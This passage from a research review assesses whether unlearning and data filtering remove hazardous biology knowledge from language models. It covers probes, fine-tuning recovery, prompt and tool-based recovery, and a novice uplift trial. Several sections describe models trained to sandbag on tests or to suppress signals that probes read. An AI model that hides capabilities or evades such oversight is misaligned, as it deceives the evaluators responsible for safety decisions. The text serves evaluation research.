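where x_correct and x_decoy are the activations for the right and wrong options. For a new question, PIR scores each option by x · w and picks the highest. Suppose the activations had two coordinates, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for decoys. Then w is (2, 0). If the options in a new question had activations (1, 5), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4), their scores would be 2, 6, 2 and 0, so PIR would pick the second option.

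In Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the study, ten known questions were enough to identify hidden answers 82 percent of the time. The signal was strongest in the middle of the network. In the last few layers it was close to the level for unknown questions, so a probe near the output could easily have missed it.

When Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers they knew to be wrong, PIR still identified the right answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 (chance is 0.25), compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer. The models also seem to use this signal to some extent. When Dingeto added w to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent when the added direction was random.

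The next tests used models that developers or researchers had changed by further training:

| Model | Change | PIR accuracy before | PIR accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer wrongly without a password | – | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breaking | – | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
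| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

For the Gemma and Qwen models, PIR's accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.35 on questions the models had never been able to answer. PIR could therefore still recover the answer after deliberate concealment and circuit breaking, but RMU lowered PIR's accuracy to about the level for those unknown questions. In the Zephyr models, RMU lowered accuracy only partway to that level.

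RMU also affected knowledge outside its target. When Dingeto used it to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, PIR's accuracy fell to 0.34 in cybersecurity, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Some of the apparent targeted erasure may be broader damage to the signal that PIR reads.

### How RMU can pass one test and fail two

Dingeto treats a fall to the level seen on unknown questions as evidence that the model has lost the knowledge rather than withholding it at the output. But the free-writing probes recovered hazardous material after RMU, and Łucki and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on ten ordinary biology examples.

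All three results can be right because the tests measure different things. PIR compares the options' activations along a single direction, and RMU makes those activations nearly alike, which leaves PIR little to detect. A free-writing probe can pick up small differences in many directions and amplify them. Fine-tuning undoes RMU's scrambling of the activations.

The experiments also used different models. The free-writing probes and the ten-example fine-tuning used Zephyr, where PIR found only a partial drop. Nobody has run all three tests on the same treated copy of Gemma or Qwen. Until someone does, a low PIR score after RMU is evidence that the answer has become inaccessible to one kind of reader, but not that it is absent.

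PIR also can't detect a model that has learned to evade it. Dingeto trained a copy of Gemma to answer wrongly without a trigger and to suppress the recognition signal as well. With the trigger, the model still answered 71 percent of questions correctly. Without the trigger, PIR's accuracy was 0.34, about the same as for unknown questions, and a stronger linear probe and a nonlinear probe did no better. But the model's answers were right only 11 percent of the time, well below chance, so it must still have been computing the right answer somewhere the probes didn't measure.

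### Scattered activations as a sign of ignorance

PIR needs a set of candidate answers, but a test proposed in *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, November 2026) does not. The test starts with a question about someone, such as Harry Potter, and a copy of the question with a different name. The model's activations for the copy are subtracted from those for the original, which mostly cancels out what the two questions have in common and leaves the effect of the name. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model contains knowledge about Harry Potter, and scatter if it doesn't.

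One of their measures splits the questions into ten batches and takes the mean squared distance between the batches' average directions. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it is 0 for identical directions and 2 for perpendicular ones. In each of ten models, the measure was higher for the TOFU benchmark's invented authors than for Harry Potter, by 1.2 on average.

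Peleg and colleagues used invented authors because they had no practical way to be certain what a model doesn't know. But a model's knowledge of a famous wizard is very easy to tell apart from its ignorance of a nonexistent author. The difference between a model that knows virology and one that has lost most of that knowledge is likely to be smaller, and the researchers didn't test technical subjects.

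They also applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the knowledge in several ways. When they put examples in the prompt, greater scatter was associated with less recovery (a rank correlation of −0.51). When they edited the activations or searched automatically for an effective string to add to the prompt, higher values on related measures of scatter were associated with more recovery (+0.48 and +0.45, respectively). They suggest, but haven't tested, that recovery from examples needs one coherent direction, whereas the other two methods work better when there are many directions to exploit.

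So a developer can't treat high scatter alone as a pass. The test is more useful for catching suppression. After gradient ascent, for example, Llama 3 8B no longer reproduced any of the target text, but its scatter was almost the same as the untreated model's. That is a good reason to test further before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

### Whether a model won't answer or can't

A test of non-use measures how a model tends to respond to the prompts in the test. It can show that the model often refuses and that known jailbreaks fail, but not how the model would respond to a new kind of jailbreak or what it could do if one succeeded. A developer who relies on non-use needs evidence on both of these questions, since the harm from a failed refusal depends on how much the model knows.

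Capability tests are supposed to provide the second kind of evidence, but a model can do badly on them while knowing the answers. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could cause it by accident, if shallow unlearning teaches a model to underperform instead of removing a capability.

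One study tested how well auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. One team fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, which the team had added to mislead the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations for deception. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five models correctly.

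The sandbaggers were hard to catch because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, including the probabilities it gave to different answers, so they made the same sorts of mistakes as a model that really lacked the ability. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors had trouble deciding which results to trust.

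In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, though training on questions from other tests didn't work. A large jump after one example suggests the ability was already there. But training on a single answer sometimes improved the honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

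Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of fine-tuning before measuring a capability, even though it doesn't reliably identify which models were hiding capabilities. They warn that models that underperform because of their own goals might be harder to restore to full performance than password-locked models. The study also used only one team of auditors and tests with clear right answers.

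PIR, which compares the answer a model recognises with the one it gives, might help separate hidden answers from unknown ones. In Dingeto's test on the password-locked Gemma, a hidden answer scored higher than an unknown one 89 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a method that used only the model's outputs. Combining the two methods raised this to 93 percent. The comparison needs a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, which a developer would usually have but an outside auditor might not.

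### What a WMDP score measures

Most of these tests use the WMDP benchmark, so flaws in its questions affect the evidence for all three targets. Always picking the longest option answers 46 percent of the biology questions correctly, and the three language models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the answer options. One of these models had a reported knowledge cutoff before the benchmark came out, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

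The team's two stricter versions of the test give lower scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4 percent on the full set, 64.6 percent without the guessable questions and 46.3 percent on the completion version. Some of the second drop may come from the harder format rather than the loss of shortcuts.

Removing the guessable questions also discards some evidence about knowledge. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on the guessable questions and by 8.5 points on the rest. If a model could answer the guessable questions by spotting the longest option alone, filtering biology papers should have barely changed those scores. Many of them probably require some knowledge of biology as well as test-taking skill.

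A model can score at chance and still know some of the answers. A model that guesses on all 868 remaining questions will usually score between 22 and 28 percent. One that knows 26 of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 27 percent on average, which is within that range, so the two couldn't be told apart by their scores. Whether those 26 facts matter depends on what they are, which can't be determined from a single score.

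A high score isn't a direct measure of danger either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use leading language models from the summer of 2025 with their safety classifiers off.

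Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, even though leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. The models often suggested incorrect materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

But so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Models have become much more capable since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

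The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. Growing cells is an ordinary technique in many laboratories, and a filter aimed at WMDP's topics might leave most knowledge of it in place. A model could therefore score at chance on the benchmark and still help a novice with basic laboratory work.

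| Target | Test | Access needed | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Rerun logged training steps | Training data, logs and saved weights | The logged data could have produced the model | Whether the developer forged the log |
| Absence | Sample the documents a filter kept | Training data | Hazardous documents are rare in the data | A small share of a huge dataset; knowledge inferred from harmless text |
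| Absence | Compare with a reference model | Both models, and usually another training run | The model does no better than the reference on the test | What the reference model itself knows |
| Absence | Retrain on some facts, test on unrelated ones | Fine-tuning | This retraining doesn't revive the other facts | Facts hidden separately |
| Inaccessibility | Linear or nonlinear probe | Activations | Probes of that type can't read the answer at that layer | Other probes and layers; fine-tuning |
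| Inaccessibility | Free-writing probe | Activations, and answers to train on | The probe can't write out the answer | Other probes; fine-tuning |
| Inaccessibility | PIR | Activations, and questions the model is known to answer | The model shows no sign of recognising the right option | Models trained to evade it; fine-tuning |
| Inaccessibility | Activation fragmentation | Activations | The model has no consistent representation of the subject | Recovery by methods that benefit from scatter |
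| Non-use | Harmful requests and known jailbreaks | Prompts | The model rarely complies with requests like these | New jailbreaks; what the model could do if it complied |
| Non-use, where a low score may hide ability | Fine-tune on a few correct answers, then retest | Fine-tuning | Simple sandbagging probably doesn't explain the low score | Models that resist this training |

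## Knowledge supplied at run time and the cost to legitimate users

A language model can use the text in its prompt as well as what it learned in training. People paste documents into prompts, and developers connect models to search engines that add documents automatically. A model with no hazardous knowledge in its weights may therefore still receive that knowledge during use. A treatment that keeps knowledge from attackers also keeps it from people with good reasons to ask, and it may make the model worse at other subjects.

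### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, x a question about the removed subject and p some added text. Their claim is that a user can often find a p for which

M′(p + x) ≈ M(x).

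Their example is a developer who wants a model never to reason about tigers. Suppose the model understands a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, and "cat" to reason about cats. A user can then describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask about it.

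Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter prompts and outputs, no matter how good unlearning becomes. They expect filters to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. They point out that a refusal can help an attacker by showing which recipes are worth pursuing.

The paper offers an argument but no experiments, and the argument works best for concepts that are easy to describe. Someone who can write out the missing steps of a technical procedure already has most of what the model lacks, so the argument matters most when the user can get a written copy of the steps without understanding them.

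### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's hazardous biology papers. Experts were supposed to know the answers, and non-experts were supposed to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions both with the abstract in the prompt (open book) and without it (closed book).

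When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking answered correctly less often, even though the prompt contained the answer. Filtering changes only what the weights hold, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the activations on any text about the subject, including an abstract pasted into the prompt. Against a person who can only write prompts, inaccessibility therefore gives some protection when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge, and absence does not.

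No model withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies the facts that filtering removed. The fine-tuning is unlikely to be the hard part of the attack, since training on Wikipedia text alone undid circuit breaking in the team's other runs.

Documents supplied at run time can also weaken trained refusals. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that agents that retrieve web pages can produce unsafe outputs even when the pages are about safety.

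### Whether a searchable answer is a real gain

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably adds little in these cases, because a person with the search tool could use it without the model. This is clearly right for their own test, since they designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract.

It is less convincing for agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, calling tools such as web search and reading the results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much removed knowledge agents recover on their own in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*. They applied unlearning to small models, then asked about the removed facts with and without tools. They scored each answer by how much of the reference answer it contained, so lower scores mean better forgetting.

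On RWKU, a benchmark about public figures, NPO lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.7 to 44.6. When both models had tools, the unlearned one scored 68.6 and the original 74.6, so the gap shrank from about 13 points to 6. On questions about copyrighted books, NPO lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it back to 29.8.

These agents chose their own searches, so the user didn't have to know where to look. But the questions were short and factual, and a person with a search engine could have answered many of them. A long task also requires deciding what to look up, reading dozens of sources, noticing when they conflict and changing the plan when a step fails. A capable agent does much of this work, which a search engine leaves to the user. The reply is probably weakest in cybersecurity, where an agent can also carry out the plan. In Hong and colleagues'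 laboratory trial, both groups had the internet, and access to models from mid-2025 did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks. That supports the reply for physical work with older models, which mostly gave advice.

Absence may still slow an agent down. Suppose a task needs forty facts that aren't in the weights, and the agent finds each one 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, it finds all forty only about 13 percent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). It can search again when it notices a gap, but it may never look for a technique it doesn't know exists. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested long tasks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

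Chen and colleagues also tried to train the agents not to search for the unlearned information. The unlearned models practised with simulated tools while another model scored each attempt, from +1 for a safe refusal to −2 for revealing the answer, with a penalty of 0.5 for risky searching that found nothing. After this training, the NPO agent's score on RWKU fell from 68.6 to 47.5. Its score on neighbouring facts, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8, though that score rose slightly for two of the other three unlearning methods.

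The extra training targets non-use, because the agent could still find the answer but has learned not to. Chen and colleagues assume an adversary who chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model. Fine-tuning easily undoes refusals, so the protection might not last long in an open-weight model.

### Working out what is missing

A model may also recover a removed fact without any new text, by reasoning from facts it still has. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made this precise. Let K be the facts a model holds, U the facts that unlearning removes and R a set of rules of inference. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

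k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R),

where Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. If a model no longer recalls that Wyatt is Camila's child but still holds that Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, the family rules in their test return the missing fact. They tried four unlearning methods on four models, with invented families. When they tried to deeply unlearn a single fact, the methods either left enough to deduce it or lost more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts.

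Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a compromise on larger models, using relationships from the Harry Potter books. A chain of reasoning breaks if any one of its facts is missing, so a developer needs to remove only one fact from each chain. They choose the set C that minimises

Σ u(t) over the facts t in C,

where u(t) is the model's confidence in a fact, subject to C breaking every chain they have found. Suppose a model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings through their father, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the two facts, or through their mother, with 0.8 and 0.7. The cheapest cut removes the facts at 0.6 and 0.7, for a cost of 1.3, while removing all four would cost 3.0.

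The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term, on 100 target facts. The first measure is how far the chains were weakened. It is 1 if every chain is broken and 0 if the model is as confident in them as before, and it can fall below 0 if the model becomes more confident. The second is the percentage of neighbouring facts that the model answered the same way as before.

| Facts removed | Gemma4-31B: chains weakened | Gemma4-31B: neighbours unchanged | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours unchanged |
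|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6 | 0.555 | 94.8 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6 | 0.947 | 61.3 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.583 | 84.4 | 0.883 | 89.1 |

The cut worked well on Qwen, but on Gemma it left many chains usable. The search had also missed many chains on Gemma, finding 1,376 valid ones, while a search of a knowledge graph built from the books found 2,794. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove a whole subject. Wang and colleagues judged the chains by the model's multiple-choice answers about each fact and didn't measure whether the model could complete the reasoning. Suppressed facts might also come back under fine-tuning.

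A model can sometimes make such inferences during training, without writing out any steps. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 only on noisy distances and directions between places with names like "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model inferred that City 50337 was Paris, and could then often identify its country and what people eat there. GPT-4 did better, though both models were unreliable on harder problems.

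This could get round any data filter, but the training data contained about 5,000 hints for each place, all pointing to one simple fact. The harmless documents left after filtering are unlikely to point so clearly to a laboratory procedure. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, also found that filtering worked better in larger models, which is some evidence against widespread inference of this kind, although those models didn't reason at length before answering.

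### What unlearning takes from neighbouring subjects

Unlearning can also remove knowledge the developer meant to keep. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid, harmless question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

They looked for holes in two ways. For adjacent topics, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the harmful texts. For topics that seemed unrelated, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only those with the highest reward. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage that scored 1, which usually meant an incomplete or gibberish answer.

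| Treatment | Adjacent topics | Seemingly unrelated topics | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers (LLMU), Mistral-7B | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5, 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on the retain set, Mistral-7B | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5, 51.6 |
| NPO with a retain term, Mistral-7B | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5, 53.6 |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5, 57.4 |

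The 98.7 percent figure is 74 questions out of 75, and it is so high because the search selected questions that the model failed. It shows that such failures exist, but not how often a user would encounter one. The questions on adjacent topics weren't selected for failure, so 75.2 percent is a real failure rate, but only for the worst of the four methods and for questions built around words from harmful texts.

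"Unrelated" is also a doubtful description of the questions that the search found for RMU. They were about as varied in meaning as the adjacent ones, and Ko and colleagues suspect that the search stayed close to biology. The RMU model couldn't give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. A biology student would notice this, although the model's general-knowledge score had dropped by only about one point.

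The holes were difficult to repair. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, training it to match the original model's outputs. This removed all the lowest-scoring answers on those questions, but a classifier then flagged 90 percent of the model's responses to the harmful prompts as harmful, up from none. With ordinary training on good answers, that figure was only 10 percent, but a new search found other questions on which the model scored 1 about two-thirds of the time. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again, three times. This kept harmful answers at zero, but new holes appeared in every round.

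### What filtering takes

Filtering seems to do less damage outside its target. O'Brien and colleagues averaged scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The unfiltered model scored 56.05 percent, and models trained with four combinations of filters scored between 55.53 and 57.88 percent. Nearly all of the best model's gain came from one test, which involves predicting a passage's last word, so the gain is weak evidence that filtering helps.

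The results for RMU make small changes on standard benchmarks less reassuring, because its benchmark scores also hardly moved. Ko and colleagues tested only unlearned models, so there is no comparable failure rate for filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that benchmarks miss. They left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of harmless biology because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Their results therefore show little about how much a virologist would lose, which is probably a lot.

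Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests how removing a whole subject would affect ordinary users. They asked their largest models health questions that people commonly type into a search engine. Answers from the token-filtered models were about four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. Filtering whole documents harmed these answers less. On other subjects, the filtered models followed instructions about as well as the unfiltered one. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and nobody is proposing to remove it, but a broad filter on virology would presumably do similar harm to a model's answers to a nurse's questions about infection.

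A provider that serves a filtered model can restore some of what legitimate users lose. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. The filtered model's ability to use what it reads then becomes an advantage. The result is much like switching on a removable module for approved users. A circuit-broken model would be less suited to this, because it has trouble using the text even when a vaccine researcher supplies it.

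### Whether the model can say that it doesn't know

A user who gets an "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but an invented answer about a drug could hurt somebody. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology material to see whether the treated models would admit what they didn't know. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, a model treated with RMU made up a description and one treated with NPO produced repeated symbols.

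They counted how often a model declined to answer or responded that it did not know, and how often it did so again when asked a follow-up question. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Declines or admits ignorance | Does so both times |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 |

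ReVa, the paper's own method, works like RMU but replaces the random target direction with one taken from the model's activations on 20 questions it had declined. Applying ReVa to BLUR, a related unlearning method, raised the share of questions declined both times to 63.00 percent.

A model trained to say "I don't know" without unlearning first often said it, but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. This was non-use that looked like ignorance. In another test, models treated with gradient ascent or NPO seemed honest because they often picked "I don't know" when it was the fifth option. However, they picked the fifth option nearly as often when Gu and colleagues changed its text to "I like the weather in California". When the position of "I don't know" varied, the NPO model chose it 19 percent of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

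Even if a model consistently answers "I don't know" after RMU, that answer is only partly true. The model can't retrieve the knowledge but may still contain it, since fine-tuning can bring much of it back. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether ReVa survives fine-tuning.

Training for honesty may also make answers on other subjects worse. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning (2026)* reports that a reasoning-based method scored 6.56 for declining and 7.75 for helpfulness on WMDP biology, while RMU scored 2.89 and 0.01. But on material the models were meant to keep, the reasoning-based method scored 2.56 for specificity, compared with 6.42 for RMU. Filtered models can probably learn to decline more easily, given how well Rathi and Radford's filtered models responded to refusal training, but they need that training too, because a model without the knowledge can still make things up.

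### Combining filtering and circuit breaking

Filtering and circuit breaking fail under different conditions, so O'Brien and colleagues applied both to the same models. Besides the open-book test, they tried putting 16 solved questions in the prompt and perturbing the model's activations in ways optimised to produce correct answers.

| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
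| Solved questions in the prompt | Weaker than circuit breaking | Resists better | Resists |
| Disturbed activations | Better on the completion version of WMDP | Better on multiple choice, in a strengthened version | More resistant than either alone |
| Abstract in the prompt | Answers well | Resists | Resists |
| Long fine-tuning on biology papers | Resists far longer than circuit breaking | Gives way early | At most slightly better than filtering |
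| Fine-tuning and the abstract | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If customers can't fine-tune a served model, the combination covers every row that applies to them. But biologists would have a model that lacks the knowledge and also reads their papers poorly. A provider could instead use filtering alone and check the documents that enter the prompt, including those an agent finds. This check is the content filtering that Shumailov and colleagues call for, and the provider can make exceptions for approved users.

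For an open-weight model, circuit breaking protects against people who use the model as they downloaded it. Fine-tuning may remove that protection and leave only the data filtering, and the user can then supply the missing text in the prompt. None of the tested combinations prevents this, so the remaining obstacles are finding the right text and getting the model to use it well.
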